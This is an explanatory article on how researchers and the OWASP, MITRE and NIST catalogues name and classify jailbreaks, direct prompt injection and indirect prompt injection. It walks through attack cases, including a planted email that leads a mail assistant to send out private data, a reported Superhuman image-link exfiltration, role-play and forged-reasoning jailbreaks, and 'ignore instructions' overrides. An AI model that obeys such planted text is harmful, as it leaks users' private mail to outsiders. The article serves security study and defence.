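# Inconsistent names for attacks on language-model systems, and the security risks they create

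## How language-model applications are attacked, and the words for it

A language-model application, such as a chatbot, search assistant or coding tool, is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the reply. An attacker can make such software harm its developer, its users or the public by putting certain text in the model's input. Since 2022, security researchers have used several names for these attacks, chiefly "jailbreak", "prompt injection" and "indirect prompt injection", but they disagree on what each name covers. Some argue that this disagreement leaves real systems unprotected.

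### One sequence of text

Suppose a company sells an assistant that works inside a customer's mailbox. The developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the application places before anything the user types. The instructions are to help the account holder with email, keep to that subject, and keep the prompt private. The developer also gives the model two tools, which are functions it can call by writing a request in a set format. One searches and opens messages, and the other sends them. The tools make the assistant an agent, an application that takes actions, often over many steps.

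When the user asks for a summary of the night's mail, the application combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model, which replies with a request to open the new messages. The application fetches them, adds them to the end of the text and sends it all to the model again. The context window, meaning all the text the model reads at once, now holds the developer's rules, the user's request and a few emails. One of those emails may come from someone neither the developer nor the user has heard of. That email is untrusted content, meaning nobody has any reason to obey its author. The model produces its next step from all the text in the context window, including that email.

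Early applications simply appended the user's text to a fixed instruction. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2022), describes a translation service built this way. When the user's text contained a new instruction, the model followed it instead of the instruction to translate.

Model makers have since added markers that state the role of each stretch of text a chat model receives: system for the developer, user for the person typing, tool for whatever a tool returns, and others for the model's own reasoning and replies. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a system prompt should outrank a user's message, and that tool output should inform the model without commanding it. In principle, this solves the problem of the stranger's email, because the email came in through a tool and the model should therefore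 read it without obeying any instructions in it.

Role markers are only more symbols in the same sequence, and they have a weak effect on how the model treats a passage. Ye and colleagues built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role a passage has for the model. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. If the labels had determined the role, the probes' reading of "user" would have fallen to about zero. It stayed between 76 and 88 per cent across four models, because the role the models assigned depended on how the text sounded. The researchers also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send a private file to an outsider. The success rate rose from 2 per cent when the planted command registered least like a user's words to 70 per cent when it registered most like them. The researchers probed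 only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

Models do resist some attacks. In another test by Ye and colleagues, an ordinary command planted in a web page worked at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one, where it worked 26 per cent of the time. Text that imitated a more trusted role raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent. Ye and colleagues conclude that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to keep track of who is speaking. A model therefore has no reliable way to tell which part of its text to obey.

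The mix-up can happen without an attacker. Willison (2024) recorded a harmless case in which a developer loaded the documentation for Willison's software into a question-answering bot and asked it for the meaning of life. The bot answered as a witty gerbil because its search had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt that instructed a model to pretend to be one.

### Three attacks on the assistant

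"Prompt attack" is a convenient umbrella term for any attack that works through text the model reads. Prompt attacks differ in who attacks, where the text enters, which boundary fails, and whom the failure harms. Three attacks on the email assistant compare as follows.

| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The user coaxes out forbidden content | The user overrides the developer's rules | A stranger's email gives the assistant orders |
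| Who attacks? | The user | The user | An outsider who knows the user's address |
| Where does the text enter? | The user's message | The user's message | An email that the assistant opens with a tool |
| Which boundary fails? | The model's safety training | The developer's priority over the user | The line between content to read and instructions to follow |
| Whom does it harm? | People whom the content endangers, and the provider's reputation | Mainly the developer | The user, and anyone whose messages sit in the mailbox |

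To jailbreak the assistant, the user asks for something the model's maker trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for a weapon, and presents the request as part of a story or role-play to get the model to comply. The attack doesn't involve the mailbox, and much the same wording might work on any other application built on the same model. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, a post of March 2024, Willison called the usual result a "screenshot attack", in which somebody publishes the model's embarrassing answer and the company briefly gets bad publicity. The worst case is that the model gives real help with a crime, though Willison knew of no example at the time. Models have become far more capable since then, so the lack of an example in 2024 is less reassuring now.

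Direct prompt injection targets the developer's rules rather than the model's safety training. For example, a user might get the email assistant to write school essays at the developer's expense or to reveal its system prompt. This often does little harm. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) pointed out that a silly answer is no crisis if only the person who typed the text sees it, and he advised developers to treat their system prompts as public anyway. The attack can matter more when other people see the output. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. Within days, users got it to disclose its instructions and announce, under the company's name, that it would overthrow the president.

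With the stranger's email, by contrast, the user does nothing wrong and may notice nothing. An outsider who wants the company's sales figures sends the user an email that includes a line asking for those figures to go to an outside address. When the user asks for the morning summary, the assistant opens the message, and the outsider's line enters the context window next to the user's request. If the model follows that line, the assistant searches the mailbox and sends what it finds to the outside address. An assistant without tools could at worst have written a misleading summary. A mailbox tool supplies everything the theft needs, because it holds private data, can send that data out, and brings in untrusted content. Willison observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that such a tool is a perfect source of untrusted content, since anyone can email the assistant and tell it what to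 do.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, built a mock-up very close to this assistant, with tools to read and send email and look up contacts in the address book. An incoming message got the model to open the address book and forward the same message to the contacts in it, where other assistants might read it and do the same. The data was invented, and they built the mock-up before comparable products reached the market.

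Researchers have since found the weakness in products. Heinzelmann and Port (2025), in *Stealing Emails via Prompt Injections*, examined an email client that adds a ChatGPT-like assistant to a Google Mail account, and found that they could hide instructions in an email's formatting where the model would still act on them. In a January 2026 case, a user of the email product Superhuman asked for a summary of recent mail, and instructions in one untrusted message caused the AI to submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's online form. According to Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the product allowed the assistant's replies to load images from a Google address, and a request to that address could carry text out with it. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the fault. Security engineers call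 this sort of theft exfiltration. Removing the assistant's "send" tool would not have prevented it here, because the data did not leave by email.

### Where the names came from

The word "jailbreak" came to language models from mobile phones. In a Federal Register rule (2010), the US Copyright Office gives "jailbreaking" as the colloquial word for getting round the locks that stop a smartphone from running other companies' software. The argument then was mostly about Apple's iPhone. Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began applying the word to prompts that got past its content filtering. Greshake and colleagues recount that these prompts typically described a bot without restrictions or a pretend "developer mode". In both uses, the person jailbreaking a product is its user, who is getting round restrictions set by the manufacturer.

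"Prompt injection" is slightly older as a term for attacks on language models. Willison proposed it on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3 dropping its task for a new one, and modelled the name on SQL injection, an older attack on database software. Goodside was probably not the first to find the weakness. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, credits the company Preamble with the discovery, which it did not publicise at first.

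In those early examples, the attacker was still the person typing. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues noticed that researchers studying such attacks had assumed this, and asked what would happen if somebody else wrote the hostile text and left it where an application would fetch it. They called this "indirect prompt injection". The attack that most endangers a user of the email assistant therefore got its name last, when "indirect" was added to a term that people had learned from translation bots and Twitter pranks.

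The names also describe different aspects of an attack. "Jailbreak" refers to what the attacker escapes from, "prompt injection" to the mixing of hostile text with trusted text, and "indirect" to the route the hostile text takes. All three can apply to a single email if a stranger sends it, the application pastes it in beside the user's request, and its wording gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The exact boundaries between the terms are still disputed. Willison concedes that they overlap a lot, and Schulhoff for some time considered jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection.

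### The claim that confused names lead to missing controls

The names for attacks matter if they affect how people defend their systems. The essay *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* (2025) says that a good name "hints at ownership, solutions, and urgency", and argues that the term "prompt injection" has limited the thinking of the whole field. If that is right, a team that has the wrong name for its problem may assign the work to the wrong people or buy the wrong product.

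Willison gave an early version of this argument in March 2024. A detector that a vendor sells for "prompt injection" but trains on jailbreaks might stop a user who is coaxing a napalm recipe out of the model, yet let through the email that asks for the sales figures. In *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, Ariel Fogel (2025) gives a reason to expect this. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training, which tends to leave traces, such as role-play or garbled text, that a filter can learn to spot. A planted instruction can be an ordinary request, such as asking an email assistant to add some recent subject lines to a reply, and only its origin makes it an attack.

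Other writers make the claim much more strongly. Kontic (2026), in *The Blue Team Guide to LLM Attacks*, calls the confusion "the primary cause of poor AI policy". Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* attributes "several 2025 breaches" to defending against both attacks in the same way, and points to vulnerabilities in the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

Promptfoo sells security testing, and Fogel writes for Pillar Security, which sells defences. Both may be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to ask for actual cases. In the article, Fogel names no team that bought the wrong control because of a word, and predicts that a filter would miss the subject-line request without testing one. A vulnerability in a coding tool shows that some control failed or was absent, but not that somebody left it out because they had given the attack the wrong name.

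Another explanation for many missing controls is that nobody has a complete one to install. Willison wrote in 2023 that he had yet to see a defence guaranteed to work every time, and the findings of Ye and colleagues suggest why one is hard to build. A company that uses the terms correctly can still leak its customers' email. In the Superhuman case, Willison traced the leak to a permissive rule about images, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had confused two terms.

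The closest thing in the early literature to evidence that inconsistent names create security risks concerns Microsoft's Bing Chat. Greshake and colleagues found that it ended the conversation when a user typed known jailbreak wording, but that such wording took effect when it arrived inside a web page. A simpler explanation fits this finding equally well, which is that the designers assumed attackers were users and gave no thought to what anyone called the attack.

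Better evidence would be a record of a decision about what to protect, showing which name the people deciding used for the attack, with some reason to think a different name would have changed their decision. A purchase would qualify if the buyer took "prompt injection" on the product page to include emails with planted instructions and went without other safeguards as a result. So would a vulnerability report that a vendor closed as only a jailbreak, even though the flaw let strangers into users' mailboxes. A test in which a filter catches jailbreaks but misses planted instructions would be weaker evidence. It would show that relying on the wrong filter is dangerous, but not that anyone chose the filter because of its name.

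## Rival definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking

A buyer who reads "prompt injection" on a product page could take it to mean any of several things, each supported by published research. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) reviewed 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for these attacks and concluded that the field's vocabulary "has fragmented". None of the more than twenty public datasets they surveyed used a standard set of attack categories. By their account, even the standards bodies OWASP, MITRE and NIST share little beyond the split between direct and indirect attacks.

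Under most definitions, the role-play request for a weapon recipe is a jailbreak and the stranger's email is a prompt injection. The two cases differ in how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, what the text pretends to be, and who the attacker is. Each definition uses only one of these differences to distinguish the two terms, so the definitions conflict on any attack that has some features of both cases.

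### Willison's test of joined text

Willison's definition depends on how the application builds its prompt. His post of March 2024, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, reserves "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that work by joining untrusted user input to a trusted prompt from the developer. Jailbreaking is the attempt to get past safety filters built into the model itself. He then gives a test: "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection". (To concatenate two strings is to put one piece of text straight after the other.)

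Under this test, the name of an attack depends on the software around the model. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques led by Schulhoff, gives two examples. In the first, a user of an application tells the model to ignore its instructions and write a threat against the president. This is prompt injection because the developer's template surrounds the user's words. In the second, the user sends a similar malicious request directly to the model, which is a jailbreak because there are no developer instructions to override. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) apply the same rule, writing that if neither an application nor a user has given instructions to override, "an attack is not an injection, however it is phrased".

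The test excludes some attacks from prompt injection, but passing it doesn't prove that an attack is prompt injection. A commercial chatbot may well combine a trusted system prompt from its provider with whatever untrusted text the user types. A role-play request for a weapon recipe would then pass the test, even though the trick would work just as well with no system prompt. Under Willison's definition, the request still isn't an injection, because an injection has to *work by* joining the texts, and here the joining contributes nothing. Damianakis and Psounis use a similar definition but would probably classify this common attack differently. They count any text that overrides the application's instructions, whatever its goal, so the same request to an assistant instructed to handle only email would be both an injection and a jailbreak.

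Willison has also broadened his wording. In 2024 he called the untrusted text "user input", which fits the translation bots of 2022 better than an attack through a stranger's email, where the user is the victim. In an August 2025 talk, he described the root cause as "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input", which covers both cases.

### Goal, disguise, access and attacker

Other researchers distinguish the attacks by the attacker's goal. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the critical distinction "lies in the objective", since an injection hijacks the system's task, while a jailbreak produces content that breaks a policy. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) likewise separates the attacks by their "different end goal", and cites Willison in support. But Willison defines injection by how the prompt is put together, so anyone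 who knew his view only through that citation would misunderstand it.

Papers that classify attacks by goal also disagree on how many categories there are. *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts three goals and therefore three attacks, which are jailbreaking, injection and "prompt leaking", meaning the extraction of the system prompt. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* also classifies by goal but treats prompt leaking as a kind of direct injection. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists leaking as one of six intents behind "prompt hacking", its umbrella term for injection and jailbreaking. Under that scheme, knowing that an attacker wants the system prompt doesn't reveal which of the two attacks they will use.

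*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) instead distinguishes the attacks by what they are disguised as. A jailbreak is disguised as a harmless prompt, and an injection as an instruction from the system. This distinction fits the usual examples but fails on an attack from Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion, which Willison has since described. A user asks how to manufacture a drug and adds a forged passage, in the style of the model's own reasoning, with an absurd argument that the safety policy allows the request. The user has the same goal as in a jailbreak, but the forged passage is disguised as a trusted part of the system, as in an injection.

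Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, sort attacks by the access each requires, which splits prompt injection between two categories. They define a "jailbreak" as an attack that needs only the user's input box and bypasses either the model's safety alignment or the application's own instructions. Direct prompt injection needs only the same access, so they count it as a kind of jailbreak. Indirect prompt injection requires access to the web pages or databases that the model consults, so they class it under "infusion attacks". They also note that "There is some confusion about the term" prompt injection.

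An attacker's access distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking better than the attacker's knowledge does, because attackers of both kinds normally don't know the details of the application. A person typing a role-play prompt to jailbreak a model needs no inside knowledge. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, likewise assume an attacker who hasn't seen the application's instructions, and Damianakis and Psounis assume one who knows only what sort of system prompt the application has.

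The remaining criterion is the attacker's identity. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that a jailbreaker is "typically the user themselves". In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) extend this observation by defining the attacks according to the authority of the command's source. In an indirect injection, the agent obeys a source that nobody authorised to give it commands. Direct injection and jailbreaking share a definition, in which an authenticated user (one whose identity the system has checked) gives a command that the agent should refuse. Siu, He and colleagues separate these two by the reason for refusing, but their main distinction is between commands from the user and commands from any other source.

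*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft's security team and academic researchers, covers indirect injection and excludes instructions that come directly from the user. Yet most of the paper, including its title page, calls this attack simply "prompt injection". *The Prompt Report* defines prompt injection as user input overriding the developer, so its readers would find the same name used here for a different attack.

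### Each category inside the other

Researchers use so many criteria that they have related the two categories in almost every possible way. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a report on a competition to build automated jailbreaks, states that "Prompt injections are a specialized subset of jailbreak attacks". It takes its description of injection from *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani and colleagues, 2023). The survey's chapter on injection opens with a warning that readers need to understand how injections and jailbreaks differ, and it describes injection as hijacking the task that a system prompt sets.

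The opposite nesting, which places jailbreaking under prompt injection, is older. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) defines jailbreak as "a process that employs prompt injection" to get round the safety features that a model's creators put in place. Strictly, this makes injection the tool and jailbreaking one use of it, but it still implies that every jailbreak involves an injection. *Counterfactual Explainable Incremental Prompt Attack Analysis on Large Language Models* (2024) also lists jailbreaks under the heading "Attack method based on prompt injection".

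*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as one class of threat and calls them "closely related and often overlapping". Damianakis and Psounis describe the relationship more exactly: "The two overlap, but neither contains the other." *The Prompt Report* describes the two as "distinct concepts".

The two definitions can overlap even within a single paper. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), a guide for practitioners written largely at IBM, gives "ignore-instructions" attacks as an example of jailbreaking. Its next entry defines direct injection as an attempt to override the instructions in the system prompt, which is what a command to ignore instructions does. The entries are compatible if the same trick can serve both purposes, but they give someone labelling prompts no rule for deciding which purpose a given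 prompt has.

Researchers have used both terms for the prompts collected in the HackAPrompt competition. Schulhoff and colleagues gave more than 2,800 people a set of applications with fixed tasks, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and asked them to make the model produce a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. The contestants wrote over 600,000 prompts. The organisers called these the largest available dataset of *prompt injections*, while Verma and colleagues present the competition's taxonomy of techniques as a classification of *jailbreaking* prompts.

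Schulhoff later changed his own definition after others corrected him in public. He had thought of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as the special case in which a chatbot breaks its company's terms of service. He says he couldn't find clear, agreed definitions when he wrote the competition paper, so he relied on what he took to be the consensus. Then Riley Goodside posted an attack on X that used invisible text, and a poster called Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it counted as prompt injection. Willison replied with his distinction, and Kai Greshake drew a diagram of it. In an early version of his post, from February 2024, Schulhoff wrote, "Anyways, I was wrong!" He and his colleagues then revised the competition paper and added a footnote about the change.

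The corrected definitions still do not settle which attacks count as jailbreaking. The revised post describes jailbreaking in one place as getting past a model's safety mechanisms and in another as coercing a model "without any developer instructions". A weapon request typed into the email assistant fits the first description but not the second, because the assistant has a system prompt. The revised competition paper defines jailbreaking even more loosely, as getting a model "to do or say unintended things through prompting", which also describes every successful prompt injection.

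### The formal definition

Liu and colleagues tried to define prompt injection mathematically. Their example is a hiring tool whose *target task* is to determine whether an applicant has at least three years' experience with a certain programming library. The employer's instruction, *s*, asks this question, and the data, *x*, is the text of the applicant's CV. The application joins the two, an operation written ⊕, and sends the result to the model *f*, whose answer, *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), should be yes or no.

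The applicant has another task in mind, the *injected task*, with its own instruction *s*′ and data *x*′. Here they amount to an order to print the word "yes". An attack *A* is any method of combining these with the honest CV to make a doctored one:

*x̃* = *A*(*x*, *s*′, *x*′)

The application cannot detect the difference and now computes *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*). The attack succeeds if the application performs the injected task instead of the target task.

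This definition is useful because it lets researchers count successful attacks. Liu and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models across seven tasks. The simplest attack only adds the new instruction to the end of the data. Others put special characters before it, tell the model to ignore what came earlier, or supply a fake answer so that the first task looks finished. Combining these methods worked most consistently. The researchers also tested ten defences and judged none sufficient. The models are from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the procedure would work on any model.

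Liu and colleagues' definition excludes many direct injections, among other things, because it covers only attacks that change the data, not the instruction. Whether a direct injection counts therefore depends on how the developer designed the product. In a translation bot, the user's text is data to be translated, so the attacks of 2022 fit the definition. In the email assistant, the user's message is part of the instruction, so a user's request for the system prompt does not.

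The words "instead of" cause a second problem. Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, one of which is whether the attacker tries to disrupt the user's original task or preserve it. Someone stealing from a mailbox has good reason to let the morning summary arrive as usual, so that the user doesn't become suspicious. The application then performs both the injected task and the target task, and a tester who applied the definition literally would record a successful theft as a failed attack.

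It also leaves out what the user wanted. Chang and colleagues imagine a document containing a line with an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. That line is only part of the content if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Siu and colleagues object on similar grounds to a 2025 definition of injection as data containing prompts that an agent then executes. They argue that this definition describes the mechanism but omits the violation, which is that the agent followed instructions from a source with no right to give them.

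The formalism doesn't cover jailbreaking. When a person asks a bare model for a forbidden recipe, there is no target task to displace.

### Six attacks under four definitions

The table applies four of the definitions to six attacks. It labels each definition by its criterion, with "joined text" for Willison, "goal" for Rababah and colleagues, "access" for Verma and colleagues, and "authority" for Siu and colleagues. Few of these researchers discuss these exact attacks, so most entries follow from the wording of the definition.

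| Attack | Joined text | Goal | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a weapon recipe by role-play from a chatbot with no system prompt | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| A user does the same with the email assistant | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| A user gets the email assistant to write school essays | Injection | Injection | Jailbreak | Injection |
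| A user extracts the assistant's system prompt | Injection | Prompt leaking | Jailbreak | Injection |
| A stranger's email gets the assistant to send out sales figures | Injection | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| A stranger's document uses role-play to overcome the model's refusal to send private files | Both | Injection | Injection | Injection |

The four definitions form six pairs, and comparing each pair on all six attacks gives 36 comparisons. The definitions conflict in 11 of them. Eight of those conflicts concern the table's two direct prompt injections, the school essays and the system prompt. The other three concern the document with the role-play, and none concern the stranger's plain email.

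These numbers depend on which definitions the table includes. A column for Damianakis and Psounis would probably make the second row "both", for the reason given earlier. The "authority" column also understates the conflict, because Siu and colleagues use the name "direct prompt injection" but group the attack with jailbreaking. Changing their entries for the essays and the system prompt to "jailbreak" would raise the total to 12, with nine from direct injection.

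Direct injection is hard to classify because it shares features with both clear cases. Like the stranger's email, it uses hostile text to override somebody's instructions, but the attacker is the user, typing into the ordinary input box, as in the weapon request. A definition based on structure will group it with the email, and one based on access or authority will group it with the weapon request.

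The document with the role-play is an easier case because its two labels can describe two steps. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) borrows the stages of a conventional computer break-in. It classes prompt injection as "initial access", which puts the attacker's instructions in front of the model, and jailbreaking as "privilege escalation", which removes a boundary that would otherwise stop the model from acting on them. Two labels are more useful to a defender than one because the attack fails if either step fails.

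### Whether there is a sharp line

Siu and colleagues make the best argument for a sharp line between direct and indirect injection, which is that a defence has to check different things for each. A defence that checks where a command came from can't stop a direct injection, because the user who sent it is entitled to give commands. Checking the wording can't reliably stop an indirect injection because, as Fogel also argued, its origin may be the only thing that makes it an attack. In support of the second point, one of the researchers went through all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two sets of tests for agents, and found for each an innocent situation in which a user might ask for the same thing. For example, emailing somebody's passport and bank details to an outside address could be part of a visa application through an agency the user had hired.

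Only one person judged whether these situations were plausible, and that person expected to find them. Some are doubtful, such as forwarding a Facebook security code to a trusted partner. But a few convincing cases out of the 45 are enough to show that wording alone can't settle the matter.

This supports a distinction between users and outsiders, which differs from the one between "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" because prompt injections can come from either group. The distinction is also less clear within an organisation. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a malicious email to the agent of a colleague in the same organisation. The system trusts internal mail, so a check on the source would pass the email. They still class it as an injection because trusting a source doesn't mean authorising every instruction from it, so someone has to decide how much authority a colleague's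 email carries.

The best argument against distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking is that both exploit the same weakness in the model. Damianakis and Psounis describe a hierarchy of authority with the model maker's safety rules at the top, followed by the developer, the user, and finally documents and tool output. Any attack in which text from a lower level overrides a higher one is the same kind of failure. It is called a jailbreak if it overrides the safety rules and an injection if it overrides the developer or user. Injections now also use personas and tricks for suppressing refusals, which began in jailbreak research.

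Ye and colleagues' experiments offer similar evidence. According to the account Willison quotes, rewording forged text to look less like text from a trusted role, without changing its meaning, cut the average attack success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. If jailbreaks and planted commands both succeed because the model misidentifies the source of the text, one improvement to the model might weaken both.

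But many jailbreaks don't depend on the model mistaking who is speaking. When a user wraps a weapon request in a story, the model can correctly identify the words as the user's and still answer. Better role-tracking wouldn't help there, and the only defence is the model's safety training. Role-tracking should help against a stranger's email and against a user who tries to overrule the developer, since in both cases the model needs to recognise that the speaker has the lower rank. This reasoning groups direct injection with indirect injection, whereas Siu and colleagues' reasoning groups it with jailbreaking. Both arguments are sound, because the first is about repairing the model and the second is about checking commands before the agent acts on them.

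## How OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify the same attacks

A security team reporting an attack can look it up in a public catalogue, which supplies a number for the report and some recommended controls. The team doesn't have to settle how researchers should define the attack. The main catalogues for language-model applications come from OWASP, MITRE and NIST. They classify the same attacks differently, largely because they were built for different purposes.

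### What each catalogue is for

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free advice on building secure software. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks so that developers and security staff know what to work on first. The current edition was released on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to Respan (2026), a company that sells attack testing for AI agents, a vote by practitioners accounts for three quarters of the weight in the ranking, and a record of real incidents accounts for the rest. The project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

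The categories in such a ranking can overlap because some are causes and others are consequences. Prompt injection is an attack method, "sensitive information disclosure" is a result, and "excessive agency", where a model has more power than its task needs, is a design flaw. All three apply if a stranger's email gets the assistant to send out sales figures.

This overlap may help explain why prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, even though practitioners voted it the top risk. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach a public database because "Teams fight injection hard" (quoted in Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). That may be true, but the count would also be low if the people recording incidents had classified many injections by their results, for example as data leaks.

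MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. Each technique is one step in an attack, and an analyst describes a whole attack by listing several. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes injection as a possible foothold from which an attacker can "carry out other steps in their operation".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines terms for attacks on machine learning in its report AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is meant to establish "a common language" on which other standards can draw. It classifies attacks by what the attacker is trying to violate, such as privacy, and by what the attacker controls. Someone typing into the email assistant has "query access", while the stranger has "resource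 control", the ability to change something the model will read. This second criterion is close to the access criterion that Verma and colleagues use.

None of these documents has legal force. But Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, so its categories can affect what a company has to show before it makes a sale.

### Different numbers for the same attacks

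The table gives the current number for each attack.

| Attack | OWASP, 2026 | MITRE ATLAS | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | LLM01:2026 | AML.T0051.000 | NISTAML.018 |
| Indirect prompt injection | LLM01:2026 | AML.T0051.001 | NISTAML.015 |
| Jailbreak | No entry of its own, but fits LLM01:2026 | AML.T0054 | No number of its own, but comes under NISTAML.018 |

OWASP puts all these attacks under one numbered entry, prompt injection. Coker reports that the 2026 edition defines it as input from a legitimate user or an attacker that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This covers the school essays, the stranger's email and the weapon recipe. The previous edition, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, explicitly included the last of these: "Jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection".

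The 2025 entry also covers accidents. In one scenario, a company hides an instruction in a job description to identify applications written with AI, and an applicant unaware of it triggers it by using a model to improve a CV. Developers have reason to care about such accidents because the software misbehaves whether or not anyone intended it. ATLAS has no obvious place for them because MITRE's injection entries all involve an adversary.

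ATLAS gives each attack its own number. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, which MITRE divides into three forms. In the *direct* form, an adversary injects prompts "as a user of the LLM". In the *indirect* form, the prompts arrive through a "separate data channel", such as a database or website. In the *triggered* form, a user's action or a system event sets off the prompt.

These categories overlap. MITRE's wording for direct injection (AML.T0051.000) includes misusing a model "to generate harmful content", which describes the role-play request for a weapon recipe. One analyst could reasonably file that request under AML.T0051.000 and another under AML.T0054, the number for jailbreaking.

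NIST mainly divides attacks into those by the user and those by others. Vassilev and colleagues define a "direct prompting attack" as one by the system's primary user. It is a direct prompt injection if the user's instructions are combined with higher-trust ones, such as a system prompt. It is a jailbreak if the attacker aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. A weapon request to the email assistant can be both, while the same request to a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak.

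Under NIST's definition, an outsider therefore can't jailbreak a model. The stranger's document that uses role-play to overcome a model's refusal, on which the research definitions differed, is only an indirect prompt injection. In ATLAS, an analyst could record it as an injection followed by a jailbreak.

NIST, however, uses "prompt injection" inconsistently. The report's index lists NISTAML.018 as "Prompt Injection", but the section with that number covers direct prompting attacks in general. NIST's glossary defines prompt injection as exploiting the "concatenation of untrusted input" with a prompt from a higher-trust party. This definition is essentially Willison's test, and it also covers the stranger's email, which NIST classifies under a different number. In the section on defences, Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompt injections" loosely enough to include jailbreaks.

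In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said the new index would allow fine-grained references to attacks and help industry build compliance-checking products. But such a product couldn't use NISTAML.018 to tell whether a company had tested for jailbreaks, direct injections or both. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the 2025 edition has carried a notice of an error on the index's first page, so a later revision may change some entries.

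### What changed between editions

NIST's earlier edition, of January 2024, treated jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection. Willison, in a post also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote that "they misclassify" it. His definition of prompt injection requires the attacker's words to be joined to trusted text. A jailbreak of a bare model involves no trusted text, so he was right by that definition. But IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* summarises NIST's direct type as a user entering text that makes a model perform unintended or unauthorised actions. By that definition, jailbreaking does belong under direct prompt injection, so Willison and NIST disagreed mainly about what the term means.

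The 2025 edition largely removes the problem by adding "direct prompting attack" as a broader class, so a jailbreak no longer has to be an injection, at least in the main text. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) lists the edition's three threats to generative AI as supply chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. The report does not indicate whether Willison's criticism prompted the change.

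NIST also changed its category for harmful use. In the 2024 edition, according to SC Media, the category was called "abuse" and covered direct injection, indirect injection and data poisoning. The 2025 edition replaces it with "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting round restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. The index lists only NISTAML.018 under this category, which again connects misuse with the person using the system.

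OWASP has kept prompt injection at number one throughout but has improved the definition. The opening of the 2025 entry referred to "user prompts" that alter the model's behaviour, although the entry went on to cover websites and files. Respan's account of the 2026 entry refers to "input", which doesn't have to come from a user and may arrive through a tool, an image or the system's long-term memory. This fits the stranger's email much better. Respan also wrongly presents instructions hidden in images as a 2026 addition, when the 2025 entry already had a scenario with a malicious prompt inside an image.

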